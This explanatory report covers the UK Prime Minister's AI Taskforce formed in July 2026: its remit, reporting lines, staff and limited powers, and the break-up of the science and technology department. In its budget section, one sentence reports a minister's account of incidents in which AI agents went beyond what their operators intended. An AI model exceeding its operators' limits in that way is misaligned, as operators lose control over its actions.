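# The UK Prime Minister's AI Taskforce: its creation in July 2026, its models and its first months

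## What was announced in July 2026, and how the centre of British government works

On 24 July 2026, four days after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, the British government announced the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government that would direct and carry out the state's strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). Lord Vallance, a scientist who had been science minister until that week, chairs it, and Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, leads it. In *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Cabinet Office gave the Taskforce two broad aims, better public services and economic growth across the country, and put it in charge of getting the public sector to use AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced AI models, was to move to the same part of government.

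### No.10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury

The centre of British government consists of three bodies. No.10 is the Prime Minister's office, at 10 Downing Street in London. Special advisers, who are political appointees, work there beside permanent civil servants, who stay on when governments change. They run the Prime Minister's working life, a press team, and a policy unit whose members each follow a subject such as health or the economy. No.10 is small, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how the British state runs, warns in *Working with Number 10*, a guide for new ministers, that it "must work principally through larger line departments". Line departments are ordinary ministries with their own fields, such as defence or transport. No.10 usually leaves them alone, but steps in when a subject is one of the Prime Minister's priorities or when something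 has gone wrong.

The Cabinet Office has its head office next door, at 70 Whitehall. It dates from 1916, when the government set up a secretariat for the Cabinet, the weekly meeting of senior ministers that is the highest decision-making body in government. Its core work is still to prepare the Cabinet's agenda and papers, take the minutes, and try to settle disputes between departments before ministers meet. Over the years it has also taken on other work, including intelligence assessment, crisis response, the management of the civil service, and teams for whatever policy the Prime Minister of the day cares about most. On paper No.10 is part of the Cabinet Office, though in practice the two run separately. The Institute for Government's *Cabinet Office* describes the result as a constantly changing organisation in which "it can be difficult to trace lines of accountability".

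In July 2026 Burnham joined the two more closely. He created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which houses No.10, the core functions of the Cabinet Office, No.10 North and the Taskforce. No.10 North is a new office in Manchester for local economic growth and for shifting power from London to the regions. Many countries with a prime minister already have a single department of this kind. The historian Anthony Seldon named Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland when asked about the plan (Markson, 2026, *Finally, an Office for the PM and Cabinet*). The Cabinet Office continues as a department, with a new arm's-length agency to handle services such as recruitment, pensions and security vetting.

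The Treasury is the economics and finance ministry, headed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, currently John Healey. Every department depends on it because it runs the budget and the spending review, which set how much money each department has, and its officials then monitor how the department spends it. George Eustice, environment secretary from 2020 to 2022, recalled in the Institute for Government's *Working with the Treasury* that even for modest proposals "often there was just an automatic block". The Treasury is small. The Institute for Government's *The Treasury* puts its core staff at 2,030 full-time equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, and its day-to-day spending in 2024/25 at £411 million, the lowest of any department.

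### The Cabinet Secretary, secretaries of state and ministers who attend

The Cabinet Secretary is the country's most senior civil servant. Dame Antonia Romeo has held the post since February 2026 and is the first woman to do so in its 110 years. According to the Institute for Government's *Cabinet secretary*, she organises the Cabinet's business, advises the Prime Minister on policy and on how to govern, helps ministers reach agreement, and then sees that departments do what the ministers agreed. Cabinet Secretaries have usually led the civil service as well, and they manage many of the permanent secretaries, the officials who run the departments. Ministers, not the Cabinet Secretary, answer to Parliament for what the government does, although parliamentary committees do question her. Romeo has also headed the OPMC since July 2026.

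A secretary of state is the minister in charge of a department and a full member of the Cabinet. Burnham's Cabinet has 22 full members. Below them are the junior ministers, the most senior of whom are ministers of state. A Prime Minister can invite a few junior ministers to attend Cabinet without making them members. Burnham invited five, including Narayan. According to the Institute for Government's *Cabinet*, ministers who attend can join the discussion, but the secretary of state above them remains formally responsible for their department's decisions. They sit at the far ends of the table from the Prime Minister, and all but the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, earn less than full members.

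A minister's rank does not always determine whether they are a member of the Cabinet. The House of Lords Library cites Lord Frost, who was a full member of Boris Johnson's Cabinet while a minister of state at the Cabinet Office. Narayan is also a minister of state but is not a member of the Cabinet. He serves in both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Jonathan Reynolds heads BIST as secretary of state, and Louise Haigh heads the Cabinet Office. Haigh is also First Secretary of State, a title that marks her as senior to other ministers but carries no fixed duties.

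A junior minister can still take decisions with legal force. Under the Carltona principle, junior ministers and officials may use the powers of the minister who heads their department, and the courts treat an official's decision as the minister's own. Narayan can therefore use Reynolds's powers, but this gives him no powers of his own, and Parliament can still hold Reynolds to account for the result.

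### How a Prime Minister reshapes departments

A British Prime Minister can usually open, close or merge departments without passing a law. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the government's guide to the rules under which it operates, makes the Prime Minister responsible for organising government and dividing its functions among ministers. Such changes are easy because most Acts that give a power to a minister give it to "the Secretary of State", without specifying which one. In legal doctrine there is only one office of Secretary of State, which several people hold at the same time, so any of them may use the power. By convention, each keeps to the business of one department. When the Prime Minister moves a subject from one secretary of state to another, the second can usually take over the existing powers at once, without any change to the Act.

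Some Acts, however, give a power to a named minister, such as the Lord Chancellor, and only that minister may use it. To transfer the power, the government needs an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975.

Civil servants call all such transfers "machinery of government changes", and the Prime Minister commonly announces them in a short written statement to Parliament. On 3 June 2025, for example, Keir Starmer announced in *Machinery of Government* that responsibility for the cyber-security of government and the public sector would pass from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), effective immediately. Burnham closed DSIT thirteen months later.

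The legal step is quick, but moving staff, computer systems and budgets takes longer. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while people adjust. Some new departments do not last. Patrick Diamond and Vijay Luthra, in Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach*, give the example of the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills, which Gordon Brown created in 2007 and which another department absorbed within two years.

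A Prime Minister cannot so easily run things directly from Downing Street. The *Cabinet Manual* notes that the office has few functions in statute. Most powers in Acts of Parliament belong to secretaries of state. Ministers may also do many things that any private person may do, such as sign a contract, but they can spend only money that Parliament has voted, and only for the purposes it has authorised. Most of that money goes to departments, in amounts that they settle with the Treasury, and the staff work there too. If a Prime Minister wants hospitals in England to use a new kind of software, the budget for it, the legal powers over the health service and the officials who know how hospitals buy software are all in or under the Department of Health and Social Care. No.10 can ask the department to act, press it to do so and chase its progress. The Institute for Government makes the same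 point about the Cabinet, whose decisions take effect only when the ministers with the legal and financial powers act on them.

### What a taskforce is

British law has no general definition of a taskforce. In government the word usually means a temporary unit with a narrow aim. Such a unit normally has no legal powers of its own. The department that hosts it employs the staff and holds the money, and a minister or official of that department signs the contracts. Its advantages are that it can concentrate on one thing and that its head can take a problem to a senior minister or the Prime Minister without first going through several layers of officials.

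Prime Ministers have set up teams of this sort under many names. Tony Blair set up the Social Exclusion Unit and Theresa May the Race Disparity Unit, both in the Cabinet Office, to work on problems that involved several departments. The best-known unit with "taskforce" in its name is the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which secured Covid-19 vaccines for the UK. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office cited it as a model for the new Taskforce, calling it "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The government also set up an AI taskforce in 2023, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which grew into AISI.

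The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is separate from the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, though the names can be confused. Starmer's government launched Taskforce RAID, a defence unit, in June 2026. Its task is to get AI tools to the armed forces, according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

### From 20 to 24 July 2026

Burnham, until then best known as mayor of Greater Manchester, was elected unopposed as leader of the Labour Party on Friday 17 July. Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons, so its new leader would become Prime Minister without a general election (DW, 2026).

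He took office on Monday 20 July, when King Charles III asked him at Buckingham Palace to form a government (Fortune, 2026). The government published its appointments through the evening in *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), a list that it kept updating. By 23:18 the list included Narayan as Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with a place at Cabinet. Narayan's post was then shared between the Cabinet Office and the culture department, which was about to take over digital policy. By the following evening, the government had changed the second department on the list to BIST.

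On Tuesday 21 July Baroness Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, issued a written statement on Burnham's behalf. It created the OPMC, with Romeo running it and Haigh expected to lead it politically. The statement was also the first official notice of the Taskforce, three days before the press release. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that the OPMC was to include an AI taskforce supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI, while AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI would all move to the Cabinet Office. The changes also closed DSIT and divided its work. Baroness Smith wrote that the changes would, where possible, "take practical effect from today".

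A fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, followed on Wednesday 22 July with a fuller account of which functions were moving where. Vallance's official biography on the government's website, *Lord Vallance*, gives the same date for the end of his time as a minister. But the government's list of appointments included him among those who had left by the evening of 21 July, and UK Parliament's *Lord Vallance of Balham* lists his ministerial posts as ending on 20 July. Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* describes his departure as a resignation.

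The officials who would run the new structure were named on Thursday 23 July. Markson (2026), in *Key officials appointed to lead No.10 North and OneGov Delivery Agency*, reported that Sam Lister, until then in charge of industrial strategy at the business department, would lead No.10 North. Cat Little would remain the accounting officer of the Cabinet Office, answering personally to Parliament for its spending. By the end of the week, 82 ministers had taken up new roles, including 24 who had never been in government before, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*.

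The Cabinet Office published its press release on the Taskforce at 14:20 on Friday 24 July. Most of the structure was already public, so the main news was Vallance's appointment as chair. The appointment came with a second post as chair of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a scheme to develop the area between the two cities. The Cabinet Office did not mention that day the adviser on AI whom Baroness Smith had promised on the Tuesday.

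## The Taskforce's remit, reporting lines, people and powers

In its press release of 24 July, the Cabinet Office gave the Taskforce several tasks besides the broad aims of better public services and growth. The Taskforce is to deliver the Prime Minister's AI agenda, and its "fundamental purpose" is to direct and implement the government's AI strategy. It will also lead on "enabling transformation and AI adoption across the public sector", where adoption means using AI in an organisation's daily work rather than inventing or testing it.

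Directing and implementing the strategy is the broadest of these tasks. Central units in British government usually either advise the Prime Minister, as the No.10 policy unit does, or press departments to do what they have already agreed to. The Taskforce is supposed to both set the strategy and carry it out. The Cabinet Office did not name a document that contains the strategy, but the obvious candidate was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Starmer's government published in January 2025.

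The clause on adoption covers the public sector, which includes hospitals, state schools, police forces and local councils, where few staff are civil servants. Councils have their own elected leaders, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments run their own schools and health services. The Taskforce could hardly tell all these organisations what software to use, which may be why the Cabinet Office wrote of "enabling" adoption. Two days earlier, the government's *Machinery of Government changes* had said that the Cabinet Office would lead on adoption "across the Civil Service" and also take over responsibility for adoption in the public sector.

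Other teams already had much the same job as the Taskforce. Two weeks before Burnham took office, the Cabinet Office advertised for an AI innovation director to coordinate and track adoption across departments (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). The director was to report to Jerome Glass, who runs a programme of civil service reform. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and oversees the state's digital services, has a chief AI officer, Kalbir Sohi. Global Government Forum's *UK government appoints first chief AI officer* describes his post, which includes testing AI tools and spreading them across government, as the most senior AI job in the public sector. GDS moved to the culture department in July, so Sohi works outside the Taskforce. The Cabinet Office did not explain in July how these jobs would fit together.

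The press release has less detail on growth and sets the Taskforce no specific economic task. BIST holds most of the government's means of supporting AI companies. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Baroness Anderson told the Lords that BIST would take the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, which has a £9.22 billion budget.

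The Taskforce's stated aims do not include security or regulation. AISI also moved to the OPMC, but the Cabinet Office left open whether it would be part of the Taskforce or work alongside it. Narayan handles both security and regulation as a minister. When the chair of a Commons committee wrote to him about AI regulation in September, Narayan (2026) replied from the Cabinet Office that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

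### Who reports to whom

Seven people have a known place in or above the Taskforce.

| Person | Post | Connection to the Taskforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andy Burnham | Prime Minister | Vallance reports to him |
| Lord Vallance | Chair of the Taskforce | Reports directly to Burnham |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister of State in the Cabinet Office and BIST | Leads the Taskforce, which reports to him |
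| Dame Antonia Romeo | Cabinet Secretary, head of the OPMC | The Taskforce also reports to her |
| Louise Haigh | First Secretary of State, head of the Cabinet Office | The Taskforce is "based with" her |
| Ollie Ilott | Director general | Runs the Taskforce day to day |
| Jade Leung | Security adviser to the Taskforce | Advises on AI safety and security |

It is normal for a unit to report to both a minister and an official. British ministers do not hire, promote or dismiss civil servants, so in any department a minister sets policy for the officials and a more senior official manages them. Presumably Narayan decides what the Taskforce should work on, and Romeo makes sure it has the staff and gets the work done.

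Vallance chairs the unit and reports to the Prime Minister, but the Cabinet Office did not mention a board, any other members, or any decision that needs his agreement. He can tell Burnham that a department is delaying, and Burnham may well act on it, but nothing in the announcement entitles Vallance to instruct Ilott. The Cabinet Office had praised the Vaccine Taskforce for its clear accountability to the Prime Minister. *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) reported that Narayan promised to work with Vallance with that unit's "urgency and importance". In the new unit, though, only Vallance reports directly to Burnham, and the staff reach Burnham through Romeo and Narayan.

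Haigh has authority over the Taskforce, even if it does not report to her, because she heads the department that houses it and Narayan is one of her junior ministers there. He is also a junior minister under Reynolds in BIST. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* notes that Haigh and Reynolds keep ultimate control over spending and priorities in their departments. It cites Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, who thought the AI minister might end up as a "first mate" to a secretary of state instead of a captain.

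Skinner's comparison is slightly unfair to the new arrangement, because Narayan was already a first mate before July. He served under Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, at a lower rank than he has now. The bigger change is that Kendall's post no longer exists. A full member of the Cabinet used to run a department devoted to science and technology, and no full member now has AI as their main subject. Dods also warns of "overlapping centres of influence" around the Taskforce unless the government specifies who controls its budget, its officials and its final decisions. The government does not appear to have done so.

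The split also affects whom MPs question. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan at both of his departments with a list of questions (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises BIST, held a hearing on 13 October. Its programme, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists three witnesses from government: Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI; Cat Little, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, a director general at BIST. Neither Vallance nor Ilott was on the list, although AI adoption was one of the subjects. Vallance sits in the House of Lords, but he cannot answer for the government there because he is no longer a minister.

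Little was the right person to ask about money because she answered to Parliament for the Cabinet Office's spending. But she is leaving to become Permanent Secretary at BIST, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cat Little appointed as new Permanent Secretary* (2026), so her successor will have to account for what the Taskforce spends.

### Narayan, Ilott and Leung

Narayan moved from Bihar in India to Cardiff at 12. He won a scholarship to Eton, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a business degree at Stanford. According to Dods Political Intelligence, he then advised ministers in three departments, worked at the investment bank Lazard and ran the European operations of Clocktower Ventures, a venture capital firm. He was also Labour's head of technology policy. He entered Parliament in July 2024 as the member for the Vale of Glamorgan in Wales, with a majority of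 4,216.

Fourteen months later he became the minister for AI and online safety at DSIT, at the lowest ministerial rank. His announcements there were mostly about computing infrastructure, university AI laboratories and support for British AI companies, though Dods notes that many of these measures came from the government's existing strategy rather than from Narayan himself. He also took online safety regulations through Parliament. In July 2026 he lost responsibility for online safety and was promoted one rank. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, quotes him describing his invitation to Cabinet as a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment to AI's importance". Dods cites a Financial Times report in which someone in the industry credited the promotion with helping to avert a wider "revolt" over the closure of DSIT.

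Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported Ilott's appointment on 10 August. Director general is the civil service grade just below permanent secretary. The Taskforce therefore has both a minister and an official leading it. Narayan leads it politically, and Ilott manages its staff.

Ilott was already responsible for much of this work at DSIT. His official biography from before the move, DSIT's *Ollie Ilott*, says he had been interim director general for AI since August 2025, with responsibility for "AI opportunities" and AISI. Those two areas are close to what the Cabinet Office took from DSIT in July. The Taskforce therefore probably began as Ilott's old group, moved to the Cabinet Office and given a larger role in public-sector adoption.

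Ilott had also been AISI's founding director, and has spent much of his career getting departments to do what the centre of government wants. Before AISI, he led the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office, which manages the Prime Minister's papers and dealings with departments. He also ran the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce and worked on Brexit from 2017 to 2020. He started out as a researcher at the Institute for Government.

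The Prime Minister's adviser on AI was also meant to support the Taskforce. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had held that role under Starmer. Jade Leung took it on in August 2025 while she was AISI's chief technology officer, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and she stayed on under Burnham. On 23 September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Narayan thanked her for work that included an AI agreement with Ukraine and the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres.

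The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course", but the government does not appear to have named one by early December. If it has not, the post has been vacant for about half of the Taskforce's existence. Leung still advises the Taskforce, but her new title covers security, whereas in her old post she also worked on public services and economic growth.

### Powers, and what happens when a department refuses

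The announcement gave the Taskforce no new legal powers and no exemption from the usual spending rules. By contrast, the defence unit Taskforce RAID has exemptions from standard financial controls, according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The Prime Minister's Taskforce also has no authority over AI companies. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs noted that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and that AISI relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

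An invented case shows how far the Taskforce could get with a reluctant department. Suppose the Taskforce wants hospitals in England to use an AI tool that writes up doctors' notes, at a cost of £30 million a year. The Department of Health and Social Care accepts that the tool works but refuses because it would rather spend the money on nurses.

Ilott would probably begin with officials of his own grade in the health department. He could not order them to buy anything, but he could show them results from other hospitals, offer technical help, or offer to share the cost if the Taskforce has money for that.

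Narayan could then write to Yvette Cooper, the health secretary, who outranks him, or raise the matter in Cabinet. The Carltona principle lets him act with the powers of the ministers above him, Reynolds and Haigh, but neither has the health budget.

Romeo could speak to the health department's permanent secretary, who has good reason to stay on good terms with the Cabinet Secretary. This would help if officials were resisting, but not much if Cooper was, because a permanent secretary takes instructions from the department's own minister and must also be able to defend the spending to Parliament as good value for money.

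Haigh could bring the ministers together and look for a compromise. If she failed, the dispute could go to the full Cabinet or to one of its committees, which now include one on AI. Cooper would have to carry out a collective decision or resign, but the government would still have to find the £30 million.

At the Treasury, Healey could set aside part of the health budget for the tool and forbid the department to spend it on anything else. He may be the most useful ally the Taskforce could have for a purchase of this kind, but the Taskforce does not report to him. He might instead side with Cooper, since Treasury officials do not generally seek new spending and departments resent having their budgets earmarked.

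The centre does have one standing control over departments' technology spending, which is that digital projects above certain amounts need its approval. The government has used this to enforce its transparency standard for algorithms, under which departments must publish details of the tools they use. The standard is policy, not law, as a minister explained in February 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, but a team that asks for money for such a tool has to comply with it. The approval process can stop a bad purchase or change its terms, but it is of little use when a department does not want to buy. GDS, which has run the approvals, is also now in the culture department.

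As a last resort, Vallance can go to Burnham without asking Romeo or Narayan first. Burnham could not sign the contract, but he could tell Cooper to fund the tool and dismiss her if she refused. Few Prime Ministers would risk a quarrel with a health secretary over £30 million, and Burnham would soon lose patience if Vallance brought him every such refusal. A department can therefore usually keep refusing, unless the Prime Minister or the Chancellor decides that the tool is worth a dispute.

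### Budget, staff, terms of reference, targets and end date

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the Taskforce's budget, staff numbers, terms of reference, measurable targets or end date. None of these are in the press release of 24 July or the fact sheet of 22 July, and they do not seem to have appeared in any parliamentary answer since.

Members of the Lords pressed for figures in July, in an urgent question to the government about the closure of DSIT. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, which he called "an eternity in AI". Baroness Anderson's reply, as Computer Weekly reported it, included UK Research and Innovation's budget but no sum for the Taskforce.

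Narayan (2026) did not mention the Taskforce in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September. He described a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators intended, and for that problem he pointed to AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The funding he listed was for other work: £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents; £210 million for the government's plan for its own cyber-security; and a further £90 million over three years for resilience in the wider economy.

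Governments have been vague about taskforces before. In June 2025 an MP asked which taskforces each department was funding, and Reeves (2025), in *Government Departments*, replied for the Cabinet Office that "this information is not held centrally". By January 2026 Starmer's government was planning new units modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. When asked how many there would be, Anderson (2026), in *Vaccine Taskforce*, said No.10 and the Cabinet Office were still considering the options.

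If the Taskforce took over Ilott's staff from DSIT, the budget for their pay presumably moved with them, and the Cabinet Office's annual accounts may eventually show the amount. Terms of reference would be more useful to an outsider than a budget figure, because they normally set out who takes which decisions, so they would show what happens when Vallance, Narayan and Romeo disagree.

The lack of targets is harder to excuse. The Cabinet Office worded the first aim as "transform public services", which could describe almost any result. The government could have set a target, such as a number of hospitals using a given tool or hours of paperwork saved in a year, and let Parliament check the Taskforce against it. The government also gave no date or condition for closing the unit, although taskforces are usually temporary.

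## The break-up of the science and technology department

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, created DSIT on 7 February 2023 by splitting the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy into three. Energy and business each got their own department. DSIT combined the old department's science work with the culture department's digital work, according to Designing Buildings' *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a critique the Institute for Government published after the closure, Heloise Dunlop calls its creation a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear logic. She writes that business and scientists welcomed DSIT, though it struggled at first to influence other departments.

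Labour enlarged DSIT after winning the election of July 2024. Starmer's government moved GDS there from the Cabinet Office, along with the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which builds AI tools for public services. In January 2025 Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that he had merged these teams with the Geospatial Commission, which works on location data, and part of a unit for the responsible use of technology. The merged body kept the name GDS. DSIT also absorbed the UK Space Agency and Building Digital UK, which extends fast broadband to places that companies would not otherwise serve. The department was still growing in December 2025, when Starmer (2025) gave it responsibility for severe space weather, previously handled by the energy department.

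By 2026 DSIT had an annual budget of £14 billion, compared with £4 billion for the business department, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026). Most of DSIT's money went to research. In Civil Service World's *'Not just a policy department'*, Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, said that with GDS inside it DSIT had become "a department that builds things".

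### Where the parts went

According to ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*, the Financial Times reported on 17 July 2026, the day Burnham became Labour leader, that he planned to abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government confirmed the plan four days later. Its fact sheet of 22 July gave only a broad outline of how the department would be divided. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* summarised a more detailed internal document, which DSIT confirmed to the trade press.

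| New home | What it took from DSIT |
| --- | --- |
| Cabinet Office, including the OPMC | AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI |
| BIST | Science and innovation policy, UK Research and Innovation, the Sovereign AI Unit, the UK Space Agency, the Met Office, the Intellectual Property Office, the Office for Life Sciences |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | GDS with i.AI, telecoms and digital infrastructure, online safety, cyber-security, digital inclusion |

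Dunlop points out that most of this restored the arrangement from before 2023. The main exception is GDS, which had been in the Cabinet Office until 2024 and had never belonged to DCMS. Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, wrote that its move to DCMS surprised many onlookers. The move means the Cabinet Office leads on getting the public sector to use AI, while the government's own team of AI engineers works for the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy.

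The fact sheet does not mention AI regulation. No department now has "technology" in its name, which Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* interprets as deliberate.

### The government's case

Ministers argued that technology should not have its own department. In *Machinery of Government changes*, the government described technology and innovation as "the foundation of all future industry, culture, and public service delivery" rather than as separate sectors of the economy. On this view, research belongs beside business policy, where officials can help a company from the first laboratory result to a factory. Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that the merger would make it easier to turn British inventions into products. The argument for DCMS was that newspapers, broadcasting and social media have merged so much that one department should oversee them all, along with online safety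 and youth policy.

Ministers drew nearly the opposite conclusion about AI. It also affects every industry and public service, but they wanted more central control over it. In a written statement, Baroness Smith called for "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre" and justified the Cabinet Office's lead on adoption by the urgency of the task. The two positions are compatible if departments will get on with science and digital infrastructure unprompted but will adopt AI too slowly without pressure from the centre. Ministers did not make this argument explicitly, though DSIT's trouble getting other departments to cooperate would have been good evidence for it.

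Markson reported that the OPMC follows one of the main recommendations made in 2024 by the Institute for Government's Commission on the Centre of Government. Hannah White, the institute's chief executive, called the decision "long overdue" and expected it to help Burnham deliver his priorities. To keep the new centre small, the government moved several teams out of the Cabinet Office, including the equalities office, which went to the housing ministry, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which went to the Department for Work and Pensions.

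White's welcome and Dunlop's criticism came from the same institute within days of each other. They are consistent, because Burnham could have created the OPMC, and even put the Taskforce in it, without breaking up DSIT.

City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* attributed the idea of closing DSIT to the Cabinet Office, citing people familiar with the discussions, and reported that Burnham's team then approved it. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the newspaper that civil servants at the centre had "always been a bit annoyed" about losing GDS in 2024. No.10 and DSIT declined to comment. The account is plausible for AI, since the Cabinet Office gained AISI and the AI strategy, but it explains less about GDS, which the Cabinet Office did not get back.

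### The objections

The technology industry began to object before Burnham took office. TechUK, the main trade association for technology companies, and the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for new ones, wrote to him that closing DSIT would be "the wrong change at the wrong time". In the letter, quoted in Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, they valued DSIT as a "single front door", where a company could find officials working on research, AI and digital services in one place. They also said the closure would send a terrible signal to a sector growing at 10% a year. Both groups had an obvious interest in keeping a department that existed partly to champion their members, but their point about the single front door is fair. A company that builds data centres might now need to talk to DCMS about infrastructure, BIST about investment and the Cabinet Office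 about AI strategy.

Dunlop's criticism is more about how government works. She calls the reorganisation "a mistake" and thinks it will be expensive and make the government lose focus, just when DSIT had got over the disruption of its creation. She also objects to splitting the AI minister's job between two departments, neither of which has GDS or i.AI. She argues that if Burnham doubted DSIT's effectiveness, he should have given it more backing.

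In the Lords on 21 July, Lord Clement-Jones used a private notice question, which lets peers raise an urgent matter the same day, to ask what the closure meant for AISI, the Sovereign AI Unit, GDS and UK Research and Innovation (Lords Whips, *Oral Questions*, 2026). One peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time". Baroness Anderson, answering for the government, said the changes would create "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework". She said where each of the four bodies would go, promised that the research budget would continue, and pointed to Narayan's place at Cabinet.

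She was less forthcoming about priorities. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat, estimated that British spending on AI was about 0.3% of what the leading global companies would spend this year, and asked whether the government now meant to concentrate on fewer fields. Anderson did not answer the question. She replied, according to Computer Weekly, that technology would fuel economic growth and that growth was a priority.

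Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, was more sympathetic to the aim and agreed there was merit in embedding science and technology across government instead of isolating them. But she worried that the closure would fragment the work and overload three departments that "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need".

University leaders changed their minds quickly. When the first reports appeared, Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, did not want universities to be "a small cog" in a large business department. Within days he was "enthusiastic about the future". Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) attributed this partly to universities deferring to their new funders and partly to ministers' efforts to win them over. But "small cog" is an odd comparison, because DSIT's budget was more than three times the business department's,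 and science brings most of the money to BIST. The risk Johnson described concerns ministers' time, which science must now share with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy.

Some people who had worked on science policy in government welcomed the break-up of DSIT. George Freeman, a Conservative former DSIT science minister, thought the department paid too much attention to AI and too little to other technologies. Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser, suggested that scientists had grown too comfortable making their case to officials who already agreed with them. Greg Clark, another former science minister, said that government has too many silos.

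### What a reorganisation costs

According to Dunlop, a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The Institute for Government's usual figures for one new department are lower, at roughly £49 million including lost productivity. Dunlop also counts the cost of aligning salaries, since officials who do similar jobs in different departments may earn different amounts. Three departments also have to absorb new staff, and three times £49 million is roughly £150 million. This calculation is crude, not least because none of the three is a wholly new department, but it suggests that Dunlop's figure is possible. The government does not appear to have published an estimate.

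Some parts of DSIT are easy to move. UK Research and Innovation, which accounts for about two-thirds of the old department's budget, is a separate body with its own staff, so the change mainly affects the officials who oversee it.

The transfer of GDS to DSIT is a better guide to the disruption than any general figure. It moved 1,226 people and increased DSIT's headcount by more than half. The government announced the move in July 2024 and finished transferring staff in the summer of 2025. Mian told Civil Service World in 2026, "I can't honestly say it's gone 100% smoothly". Christine Bellamy, one of the two officials in charge of GDS, said the department still had a "snagging list". Onwurah's committee found that delays from the move, combined with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's plan for digital services.

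Laura Gilbert, a former director of i.AI, said that the people affected by the 2024 change received new laptops only in the week that Burnham announced the next change. A member of the Lords quotes her in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*. If she is right, the formal transfer took one year and the new equipment took two years to arrive. The twelve months of disruption that Lord Tarassenko predicted in the Lords may therefore be optimistic. Based on the headcount figures, the closure of DSIT directly affects up to three times as many people as the 2024 transfer, not counting the Space Agency and Building Digital UK.

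### GDS in the Cabinet Office

It is harder to test whether AI adoption needs the authority of the centre of government. The nearest comparison is the Government Digital Service (GDS), which spent more than a decade in the Cabinet Office trying to change how other departments used technology.

GDS launched GOV.UK, the single website for government services, in 2012. Margetts (2016), in *Back to the bad old days*, recalled that the team quickly won praise for its approach and early savings. But by 2016 its leadership had left three times, and the largest departments had begun to reassert their authority over it. A Commons committee later came to a similar view, according to UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government*. The MPs dated the loss of momentum to 2015, when Francis Maude stepped down as Cabinet Office minister. They found that political leadership had been lacking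 since then, that the purpose of GDS had become unclear, and that it lacked the authority to bring about change.

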